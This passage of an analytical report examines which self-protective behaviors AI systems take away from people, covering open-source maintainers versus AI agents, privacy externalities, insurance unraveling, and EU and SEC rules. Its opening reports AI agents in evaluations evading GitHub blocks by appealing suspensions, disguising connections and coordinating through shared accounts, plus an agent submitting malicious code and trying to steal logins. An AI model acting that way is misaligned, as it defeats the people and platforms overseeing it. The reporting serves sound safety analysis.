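A maintainer who cannot trace the agent can still try to keep it out. He can block its account or accept contributions only from people he has approved. He can also demand proof of personhood, which is evidence that each account belongs to a human and, ideally, that no human has more than one. A CAPTCHA is a weak form of this proof, and stronger forms include an identity document or a meeting in person.

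| Question | Blocking the account | Closing the project to outsiders | Demanding proof of personhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does he know of it? | Yes | Yes | He knows CAPTCHAs, but perhaps not the stronger forms |
| Do the rules permit it? | Yes | Yes | Usually, but collecting identity documents brings legal duties |
| What does it cost? | Seconds for each account | Help from strangers | Time and privacy for every contributor |
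| Does it work? | Only until the agent uses another account | Yes against pull requests, but not against emails or articles | Partly, since a person can lend an agent their proof |
| Does it draw attention? | Yes, the agent may notice and respond | Yes, from contributors he shuts out | Yes, from people who refuse to give it |
| Does it depend on others? | On GitHub, to stop new accounts | On approved members, who must protect their logins | On whoever issues the proof |
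| Does it cover data the operator already holds? | No, the agent can still use his email address | No, his earlier code and address remain public | No |

Blocking did little against the agents in UK AISI's tests, though it works against a person who gives up when ignored. After GitHub suspended one account, an agent appealed. Agents also opened accounts through services that disguised where they were connecting from, and shared accounts by leaving each other messages on GitHub. An agent can open a new account with little effort, but the maintainer has to recognize each one before he can block it.

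Closing the project to outsiders would have kept out the malicious pull request, but also Demir, who was a stranger to the project too. A project that depends on volunteers would lose future contributors this way, and the maintainer would have to do more of the work himself. The agent also tried to steal login details, and closing the project wouldn't stop an agent that had taken over a member's account. A notice banning AI agents would do less harm to the project, but like a line in robots.txt, it works only on those who respect it.

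Järviniemi and colleagues provide some evidence that sign-up checks can help. When Mythos 5 did not deliver an attack in their simulated challenges, it mainly cited practical obstacles. In one run, it gave up on opening a GitHub account because of a CAPTCHA. This shows that an obstacle can stop an agent, but because another AI model was simulating GitHub, it doesn't show that a real CAPTCHA would. In the July incident, the agent got past GitHub's real sign-up checks.

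Stronger proof would make blocking more useful. If each person could have only one account, an operator who lent his proof to an agent could not easily get another after a block, and the agent could not have added a second account to support the first. But the proof wouldn't show who was typing. An honest contributor who lets an agent write all her code would pass, and so would a fraudster who pays people to lend him their proof.

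Checks that users are human mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no identity document or can't solve a CAPTCHA. A contributor who uses a pseudonym because her employer disapproves of the project would have to trust whoever checks her documents. A credential issuer can, in principle, confirm that she is a person without telling the project who she is, but she still has to identify herself to the issuer. The man with debts would face the same problem if his forum introduced such a check.

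Demir's test of the code protected myNetwork, and it would have worked just as well if a human had written the code. Testing, like calling the granddaughter back on her own number, doesn't depend on recognizing AI. But it takes time and skill, and an agent can produce pull requests faster than a volunteer can test them.

The woman selling her car can similarly look up what comparable cars have sold for and settle on her lowest price before she advertises. Then she doesn't need to know whether five low offers come from five people or from one agent. She could instead block buyers' agents or demand proof of personhood, but the first might lose her the best offer and the second would put off ordinary buyers.

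## Protection that depends on other people or moves harm onto them

The woman selling her car can set her lowest price without anyone's help, and nobody else is worse off for it. Few protections meet both conditions. The team leader who booked a room as soon as the calendar opened had an advantage only because her colleagues didn't do the same. If they all had, the room would have gone to whoever clicked fastest.

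The seven questions already cover whether a behavior depends on other people, but the number of people who adopt it also matters. Other people can reveal what someone is hiding, and their openness can make her secrecy look suspicious. Her precautions can also lead an offender to target her neighbor instead, which is called displacement.

### What contacts' posts reveal

After someone deletes her Twitter account, her friends still post about the same places, jokes and news. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) measured how much such posts reveal about a person in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*. They collected about 30.9 million public posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each user mentioned most often, and estimated how well an ideal program could guess the next word a user would write.

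A typical user's own earlier posts left about 6.6 bits of uncertainty, which is like choosing among 2^6.6 ≈ 97 equally likely words instead of a vocabulary of about 5,000. On average, an ideal program would guess right 53% of the time. The posts of eight or nine contacts were enough to do as well without using anything the user had written. The researchers then extrapolated to a larger number of contacts:

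| Posts available to the program | Words it could guess, at most |
|---|---|
| Strangers' posts | 51.2% |
| Contacts' posts | 60.8% |
| Contacts' posts and the user's own | 64.0% |

Bagrow and colleagues conclude that a platform could keep about 95% of its predictive accuracy for someone who leaves (60.8% compared with 64.0%). That overstates how much friends reveal, because a platform could guess about half of the person's words from the posts of strangers, who share the same language and news. Contacts account for 9.6 of the 12.8 points above that level, or three quarters, so leaving would still remove only the remaining quarter.

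These figures are upper limits, and nobody built a program that reached them. Guessing someone's next word is also different from discovering that she is in debt. All the users were active on Twitter, so some of their contacts' posts were probably replies to them. After someone leaves, the replies stop and the older posts go out of date. But a program that also had other records could learn more than it could from the posts alone.

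Contacts who often mentioned the user were more informative, while those who posted eight times a day were 23% less informative than those who posted once a day. A close friend who rarely posts may therefore reveal more about the user than an acquaintance who posts constantly.

### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

Sharing also weakens other people's reasons to keep their data private. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a platform that wants to buy data from two people. Suppose they are brother and sister, and that full information about each is worth $1 to the platform. He values his privacy at 50 cents, so he sells. She values hers at $10, an invented figure, and would normally refuse.

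But his data also describe her. If the correlation between their data is ρ, the platform can infer a share ρ² of the information about her from his data alone. Selling her data would reveal only the rest, so the least she would accept is 10 × (1 − ρ²) dollars.

| Correlation | Share of her information already known | Least she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $10.00 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $7.50 |
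| 0.9 | 81% | $1.90 |
| 0.99 | 98% | $0.20 |

When the correlation between the siblings' data is 0.99, the platform profits by buying from both. Once she sells, her data reveal nearly everything about him, so his price falls to about a cent. The platform pays 21 cents for information worth $2 to it, while the siblings lose privacy they valued at $10.50. The overall loss is $8.50, even though both agreed to sell.

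An observer who saw only the prices would conclude that she hardly cared about privacy. People often conclude the same about users who give their data away, and the model shows why that can be wrong. Such trade isn't always harmful, since the sale would create more value than it destroyed if she valued her privacy at less than $1. The model also assumes that people know what others have revealed about them, which few do.

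Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. They propose an intermediary that removes from each person's data whatever would reveal something about others, whereas anonymization hides the person who shares. For siblings this similar, the intermediary would leave almost none of the brother's data to sell, and the sister can't set one up herself.

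### Relatives and US immigration forms

Some US rules affect people through their relatives. In February 2026, the White House budget office allowed US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) to ask for social media accounts on nine forms, including those for citizenship, asylum and permanent residence. The approval runs until February 28, 2027, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS proposes to collect social media identifiers on certain forms*. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute, puts the number of applicants at more than three million a year. USCIS may also be able to collect the accounts of applicants' family members, according to ILRC's *What Noncitizens and Citizens Should Know About Protecting Your Online Presence*.

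Some US visa applicants must make their social media profiles public. IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) reports that this requirement has applied since October 1, 2026 to foreign journalists, certain Canadian and Mexican professionals, and those professionals' dependents. A husband who makes his profile public to accompany his wife may also expose friends who appear in his pictures and never applied for a visa.

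Another plan covers visitors who don't need a visa, about 14.5 million applicants a year (Brennan Center, 2026). In December 2025, US Customs and Border Protection proposed making them list five years of social media accounts. According to Vialto Partners' *CBP announces proposed significant data collection changes to ESTA application process*, the plan would also ask for the names of their parents, spouses, siblings and children, and the phone numbers those relatives had used in the past five years. Van der Velde (2026) reports in *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal* that, as of December 3, 2026, the plan had not been adopted and the social media question was optional. A similar plan from 2022 came back from White House review with the question still optional. If the new proposal is adopted, a woman who has never used social media or visited the US could end up in a US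 database because her brother visited Florida.

### When refusing counts against a person

A person can control her own data completely and still come under pressure to hand it over. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) describes car insurers that offer a discount to drivers who install a monitor. In a process economists call unraveling, safe drivers volunteer first, which gives the insurer reason to think worse of those who refuse. The next safest drivers then volunteer too, and eventually refusing looks like an admission of bad driving.

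Suppose ten drivers have safety scores from 1 to 10, one driver at each score. Each driver can prove her score at no cost, and the insurer assumes that anyone who stays silent has the average score of all the silent drivers. A driver discloses her score if it is higher than that average.

| Round | Scores of the silent drivers | How the insurer treats them | Who now discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | 5.5 | 6–10 |
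| 2 | 1–5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1–3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1–2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

By the end, the insurer knows every score, even that of the one driver who never disclosed it. The driver with a score of 5 was better off when everyone was silent, but she discloses because the insurer would otherwise treat her as a 3. The scores the insurer assigns add up to 55 both before and after, so the safe drivers gain only what the others lose.

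Some people would call that fair, because careful drivers no longer subsidize reckless ones. Monitoring may also make people drive better, a benefit that fixed scores leave out. But Peppet argues that disclosure under this kind of pressure is hardly voluntary, and that privacy law has mostly tried to give people control over their data, which doesn't help if they have to use that control to disclose.

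The process stops early if proof is costly. With a cost of c points, the best of the silent drivers, whose score is k, discloses only if

k − (k + 1)/2 > c, which means k > 2c + 1

When disclosure carries a burden of 2 points, drivers with scores from 1 to 5 stay silent, and the insurer treats them all as a 3. If a cheaper monitor reduces the burden to 1 point, the drivers with scores of 4 and 5 disclose as well. If the burden is 5 points, nobody discloses. The burden can include the discomfort of being watched, so drivers who stay silent because they strongly dislike monitoring help conceal those with something to hide.

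Unraveling also stalls if the insurer can't tell whether a silent driver has a bad score or no score. Social norms can slow it too. In a study of colleges that made SAT scores optional, Black and female applicants often withheld reasonably good scores, perhaps because they considered the test unfair. Peppet doubts that these limits will help much against companies that know what to ask for and can easily check the answers.

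A ban on asking rarely works, because people with good answers volunteer them. One of Peppet's students learned that another woman was telling every interviewer, unprompted, that she didn't want children in the next five years. The student felt she now had to say something similar. Forbidding people to volunteer such facts would conflict with free speech. Banning the *use* of the information works better, since a good answer then brings no advantage. A 2008 US law bans health insurers from using genetic information this way, though Congress took more than a decade to pass it.

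Companies can also count on unraveling. When the biometrics company Global Rainmakers was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León, one of its executives predicted that everyone would eventually join, because "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you". People with nothing to hide had a reason to enroll, because it made banks and buses more convenient to use, and each person who enrolled made those who refused more conspicuous. Those who refused therefore had less cover than the coworkers who left a monitored chat, who could hide among others who left for harmless reasons.

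In its *Generic Clearance for the Collection of Social Media Identifier(s) on Immigration Forms* (2025), USCIS promises not to deny anyone a benefit for having no social media presence. But if an applicant leaves the question blank, USCIS may delay the case or be unable to decide it. Someone who has accounts and declines to list them is therefore worse off than someone who never had any.

### When harm moves next door

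Suppose a burglar will break into one of ten houses on a street and avoids any with a visible alarm. Without alarms, each house has a 10% chance of being chosen. If one family installs an alarm, its risk falls to zero and everyone else's rises to about 11%. If nine families do, the tenth is certain to be burgled. Once all ten have alarms, the burglar may give up, but if he breaks in anyway, each family's risk returns to 10% and each has paid for an alarm.

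A hidden precaution works differently. LoJack is a radio transmitter concealed in a car so that police can find the car after a theft. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so it doesn't make them less likely to choose a car that does, and any fall in theft benefits all owners. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied this effect in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*.

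NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that car theft fell sharply when LoJack arrived, by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other causes may explain part of these declines, but rates of other crimes changed little, which is evidence against a general fall in crime.

Ayres and Levitt also estimated that owners who install LoJack receive less than a tenth of the benefit, so too few people have a reason to buy it. The benefit to others depends on thieves not knowing which cars have a transmitter. If a manufacturer advertised that one model always had one, thieves could steal a different model.

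### Attacks that cost almost nothing

The contrast between visible and hidden precautions applies only partly to AI. The burglar goes next door because he can rob only one house at a time, but a fraudster with automated calls can try every number on a list. The grandfather's neighbor gets a call whether or not the grandfather hangs up. Visible protection against automated fraud therefore does less harm to others.

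Harm still moves from one person to another wherever some part of the attack is scarce. In the scam compounds, the senior workers who close the deals can handle only so many victims, so if one drops out, they have more time for the next. The same applies to couriers who collect cash. As AI takes over more of this work, less harm will move between people, but only because fraudsters will be able to pursue all of them.

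Hidden protection also deters less when attackers lose little by failing. A thief who picks a car with LoJack may go to prison, while a fraudster who calls a family with a code word loses a few cents. Suppose a call costs 5 cents and one person in 10,000 pays $9,000, so the average call brings in 90 cents. If 90% of families adopt a code word that always works, the average falls to 9 cents and the calls are still profitable. The calls become unprofitable only when more than about 94% of families have a code word, or about 99% if a call costs 1 cent. Until then, code words protect only the families who have them.

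A hidden precaution that penalizes the attacker would work more like LoJack. If one call in 10,000 led to the seizure of $10,000, each call would cost the attacker an average of $1 more, and the fraud would lose money even if nobody had a code word. The markers that Chocron and colleagues proposed for tracing agents could have this effect, provided an operator couldn't detect or remove them and tracing led to a real penalty. A fraudster using a stolen account in another country might face little risk of one.

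### Testing each behavior twice

An analyst should therefore test each behavior twice, once assuming that only one person adopts it and once assuming that everyone does. The second test should also account for the operator's likely response and for people who can't adopt the behavior.

| Behavior | One person does it | Everyone does it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a social network | Contacts' posts still reveal much about her | There are no new posts to analyze, but old copies remain |
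| Refusing a driving monitor | The insurer may assume she drives badly | The insurer learns nothing from a refusal |
| Booking a room early | She gets the room | The fastest person or program gets it |
| Fitting a visible alarm | The burglar goes next door | The risk returns unless he gives up |
| Agreeing on a family code word | Her family is safer | The calls may stop altogether |
| Closing a software project to strangers | An agent may try another project | Newcomers have nowhere to start |

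Leaving a network or refusing a monitor works well when a population does it but poorly for one person alone, so advising an individual to do either is of little use unless others join her or a rule protects those who refuse. Booking early and fitting an alarm help the person who does them but can leave the population no better off, so a survey of satisfied users would overstate the benefit to the population.

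The second test usually has to be a calculation or a thought experiment, because analysts rarely find a behavior that everyone has adopted. They should also consider the intermediate stages of adoption. If nine houses on the street have alarms, the family in the tenth, which perhaps couldn't afford one, is certain to be burgled. Neither test would show this.

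## Turning the findings into safety requirements

The last step is to decide, for each behavior that a system has made unavailable, what someone other than the affected person has to do about it. There are four possible responses:

- Restore the behavior, by changing the system until the behavior works again.
- Replace it, by having an institution such as a bank or a court provide the protection.
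- Compensate people for losing it.
- Keep the system out of use.

Restoring what people lost is usually the first option to consider, because they keep control and don't have to trust anyone new. It works when the operator controls the cause of the loss and can change it without giving up the system's main benefit. The manager's calendar assistant, for example, could wait an hour before booking a room. Nobody can restore the grandfather's ability to recognize a fake voice, because the people who clone voices won't follow a rule, so a bank has to protect him instead. Compensation suits losses that money can repair, if someone can identify the victim and someone is liable to pay. Keeping a system out of use also deprives the people who would have benefited from it, but it is the right response if the harm is serious and no other response would deal with it.

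The table gives a sample requirement of each kind. The pass marks are invented, and whoever sets real ones has to decide how much failure is tolerable.

| Response | Lost behavior | Requirement | Measure and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | Booking a room early | The assistant books nothing in the first hour after the calendar opens | Over three months, other staff get the room they ask for at least 90% as often as before the assistant arrived |
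| Replace | Recognizing a caller's voice | The bank's staff can tell a customer who calls back whether the first call was genuine | At least 95% of test callers get a correct answer within five minutes |
| Compensate | Avoiding cameras by taking another street | Police pay a fixed sum to anyone they stop because of a false match | At least 95% of payments arrive within 30 days, and nobody has to file a claim or give up the right to sue |
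| Don't deploy | Posting under a pseudonym | A company doesn't release a service that can identify forum users who are trying to hide | The service names no more than 4 of 1,000 volunteers who have done their best to hide |

A pass mark means little without enough tests. If a bank fails a share p of callers, the chance that n test calls all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a bank that fails one caller in seven still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. To be 95% confident that a bank fails no more than 5% of callers, an analyst needs 59 straight successes, or 299 for a limit of 1%. The limit of 4 in 1,000 follows from the same reasoning, since a service that could name 1% of such people would name four or fewer of 1,000 only about 3% of the time. The test calls also have to include busy hours, when a customer calling about a real warning is most likely to be left on hold.

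The company should set its limit before it runs the test, or it will be tempted to move the limit once it sees the result. Even if the company kept to its limit, pseudonyms would not be safe again, because other people's models can also identify who is behind them. Similarly, paying someone for a false match compensates them for being stopped but doesn't remove the cameras from the street.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

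The closest legal counterpart to this kind of analysis is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some operators in the EU will have to complete before they first use a high-risk AI system. European Commission's *Article 27* sets out the relevant part of the AI Act. The operator has to describe:

- how it will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
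- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the operator will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

None of the six items Article 27 requires covers what affected people can still do to protect themselves. The item on complaints comes closest, but complaints help only after something has gone wrong. A city could describe its camera network under all six headings without anyone checking whether the side streets are free of cameras. Article 27 also doesn't oblige the operator to consult residents. It lets the operator rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, so a hospital could reuse one from a hospital with very different patients.

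The duty covers public bodies, companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, and private providers of public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of these services. The duty does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses a résumé scanner or a campaign that uses an AI agent to text voters.

The duty is one of the rules for high-risk systems that have been postponed to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) objects that the delay rewards companies for putting systems on the market before the deadline, because those systems may then escape the rules.

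The amended text from the Council of the EU lets an operator refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating points already covered there. EDRi accepts this where the two assessments overlap, but fears that some operators will cite the data protection assessment and skip the rest. Some harms don't come from personal data. An assessor could find nothing wrong with how the manager's assistant handles calendar entries and never notice that other people can't get a room.

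The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for operators' fundamental rights impact assessments on November 16, 2026, and will take comments until January 15, 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The draft follows the six items in the law. A question about which protective behaviors the system removes would fit under the item on specific risks of harm, and could be proposed during the comment period.

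An assessor might record the answers using a method for EU-funded researchers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) presents the method as ethics advice, not official guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it rates likelihood and severity separately for each right on four levels, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. Averaging would hide a serious harm among several trivial ones, just as adding up the seven answers would hide the one that makes a behavior useless.

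### Developers' safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable models write safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage large-scale risks. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to have one. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part of the code that covers who at a company is responsible for these risks. The framework must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The company must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

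None of these four responsibilities includes finding out what affected people can still do. But the structure would suit the requirements in the table, because each needs an owner and someone else to rerun the test. GovAI found that some developers' policies let them weaken safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones, but the woman whose pseudonym no longer hides her identity is not helped when a second company can also identify her. A requirement with a fixed, dated baseline would also close this gap.

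### What companies tell investors

American securities law is one of the few that require companies to disclose AI risks to the public. A company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to describe its material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well these disclosures cover harm to people other than investors. They used 24 types of risk to match their database of incidents to 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event.

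| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only afterwards | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only beforehand | 7 (0.4%) |
| Neither before nor after | 950 (50.0%) |

The gaps are concentrated in harms to society. Of the incidents where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, 33% involved a type of risk that companies never disclosed. For damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power, the figure was 98% (165 of 169 incidents).

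Two incidents involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, illustrate the difference. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings already covered that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet's filings did not cover that type of risk before or after the incident.

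Allmendinger and colleagues explain this by looking at who can make the company pay. A company whose chatbot harms its users can lose customers and face lawsuits, which matters to investors. When a harm is spread across the public, hardly anyone has a legal claim, so it may never become a financial risk. Fraud also fits this explanation. Companies never disclosed the type of risk in 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved other people misusing a platform that the law largely shields from liability.

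Disclosure is improving overall. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But for harms to society, the share has barely changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

The figures probably overstate how much companies disclose, because a general sentence about the right type of risk counts as disclosure. The sample also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC and overrepresents large, English-speaking firms because the press favors them. Allmendinger and colleagues could observe what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so some of the undisclosed harms may have been expensive.

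They suggest either requiring companies to disclose harm to others whether or not it costs the companies money, a standard known as double materiality, or having regulators impose fines large enough to make investors care. Some evidence supports the second remedy. A court approved a $650 million settlement of a privacy case against Facebook, and eight months later, in November 2021, its owner Meta switched off the site's face recognition. A resident wouldn't learn from either remedy whether the side streets still work, though a company facing a fine would have more reason to find out.

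### Who should carry the defense

Slupska and Tanczer object that safety guides shift the burden onto victims, and the same objection applies to this whole approach. An analyst who spends months studying how people hide, move and keep quiet may end up advising them to do those things better. The four responses partly address this, since each gives the work to an operator or an institution. In the table, the only new task for an affected person is to hang up and dial the number on a card.

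The objection still partly holds. An insurer could read that calling back works against voice clones, then refuse to pay a customer who didn't call back. The analyst should therefore record who could not use a protective behavior, and what burden it imposes, as prominently as whether it works.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make the case for putting most of the defense in the hands of institutions. They start from the limits of controlling the models themselves. Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year, so more developers can do it, and some will release theirs without safeguards. Others' safeguards can fail, or thieves can steal the model. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. Society therefore has to reduce the harm that a given AI capability does once it is widely available, and they distinguish three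 places to intervene:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier for the person attempting it.
- Defense stops the attempt from succeeding.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards.

For the fraudulent call to the grandfather, avoidance could mean making his number harder to buy, defense could mean a bank he can reach by phone, and remedy could mean a refund. Bernardi and colleagues point out that pedestrian deaths on British roads have fallen partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because pedestrians take more care. This suggests that people targeted by fraudulent calls should not have to rely on their own caution alone.

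However, institutions can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues say society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Institutions can also cause the harm themselves. For this reason, *Technologies of Resistance to AI* (Agnew, McKee and colleagues, 2023) argues that "AI should be resistible", meaning that the people a system acts on should be able to change or stop what it does to them without its owner's permission. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, judge each tool for resisting AI by who has to agree to its use, what skills it takes, how fast it works and what risks it carries. The table gives three of their ratings.

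| Tool | Who has to agree | Skills and resources | Speed | Risk to those who use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | People who are harmed and people who are not | Often more than the affected group has | Too slow for one person's emergency | Little or none |
| Organizing, as in a union | Only the affected group | Knowing about the harm | Too slow for one person's emergency | Can be worse than the harm |
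| Privacy tools | Only the person harmed | Often technical | Immediate | Less than the harm |

No tool that Agnew and colleagues rate gets the best mark on all four criteria. The ratings are their own judgments and don't cover whether a tool keeps working. They call apps that protect photographs from face recognition a promising direction, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had defeated one of these apps, LowKey, two years earlier.

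The disagreement matters most when the institution is the operator or depends on it. A bank that has to refund its customers has a good reason to stop fraud, so relying on it makes sense. The migrant domestic workers who named government surveillance as their main threat can't sensibly rely on the government to protect them from it. For them, a requirement that preserves some way to hide or stay silent, even one that few people use, is worth more than a complaints office.

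### Escape routes that offenders also use

A side street without cameras helps a wanted man as much as it helps a woman who dislikes being scanned, and a pseudonym can protect a scammer as well as a man with debts. Making it possible again to avoid cameras or use a pseudonym therefore also harms victims of crime.

Agnew and colleagues reply that powerful people already have stronger tools, such as money and the police, so new ways to resist mostly help the weak. They add that surveillance often leaves the causes of crime untouched. They consider any ability to undermine useful systems "a feature, not a bug", because it forces builders to win broad consent. But this overlooks people who didn't consent to the resistance, such as the woman who fled a violent partner and is less safe if he can walk past a camera unrecognized.

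A better reply is that the analysis shows which defenses a system takes away from people, but doesn't require anyone to restore them. In Croydon, police arrested one person for every 2,700 faces they scanned. Whether that justifies scanning everyone else is a political question, and people can argue about it more usefully if they know what those people have lost. The objection also applies to fewer behaviors than it seems to, because calling a bank back, freezing one's credit and agreeing on a family code word give an offender almost nothing. For hiding and moving, a requirement can be selective. It could, for example, let police use live facial recognition only to look for people suspected of serious violence.

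### Disasters that nobody can avoid alone

Individuals can't protect themselves from some catastrophes. Bernardi and colleagues describe terrorists who use AI to shut down a power grid. A family can store water and batteries, but it can't keep the hospital running. A careless comparison with and without the system would be misleading here, because people can't protect themselves in either case. The two columns would match, and a reader might conclude that the system does no harm.

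The analyst should say that the method doesn't fit such a case and leave it to others. The measures that help are institutional, such as finding and fixing software flaws before attackers find them, giving hospitals backup power, and practicing how to restart the grid. Limits on what models can do also matter more here, because compensation can't make up for mass deaths.

The method can help somewhat with another of their examples, in which society gradually loses control to AI decision-makers. No single person intends this, but institutions hand over one decision after another because AI seems more efficient, until humans can no longer oversee the important ones. Some early signs would appear in ordinary cases, such as when a job applicant or a patient finds that no human can overturn a decision. An analyst could detect part of the trend by measuring each year how often appeals reach a human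 who can overturn the decision. The method would miss decisions with no obvious affected person to ask, such as those made inside an army or a company's board.

### Signs of a poor analysis

The easiest failure to spot is listing behaviors that nobody has tried. An analyst might write that travelers can decline a face scan because a website lists that option, or that residents can avoid the cameras because a map shows other streets. Each entry in a sound analysis includes the date, system version, number of attempts and result. If no test was possible, the entry reads "unknown", and any requirement that depends on it has to wait until someone can test it.

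Another mistake is treating one typical person as representative of everyone. Suppose 100 travelers ask to skip the face scan, and 96 get a manual check without trouble. If the other four were the only ones who spoke no English, the option to refuse failed for everyone in that group, despite a 96% success rate overall. The analyst should set a separate pass mark for each group that faces different risks, and test enough people in each group to tell whether it was met. By the earlier calculation, four successes in a row would be far too few.

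The last sign is a result with no date for a retest. Tests need repeating when models improve, as the photograph-altering tools showed, but a lower price can matter just as much. Suppose a debt collector pays $2 to search for a debtor's forum account, and one search in 100 helps him recover an extra $50. The average search brings in 50 cents, so he doesn't bother. If the price falls to 20 cents, he will search for everyone on his books, even though the software is no better.

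Article 27 is also weak here, because it requires an update only when the operator considers that something in its assessment has changed. A safer rule would name in advance the events that trigger a retest: a new model, a large fall in price, a new source of data, or a report from an affected person that a protection has stopped working.
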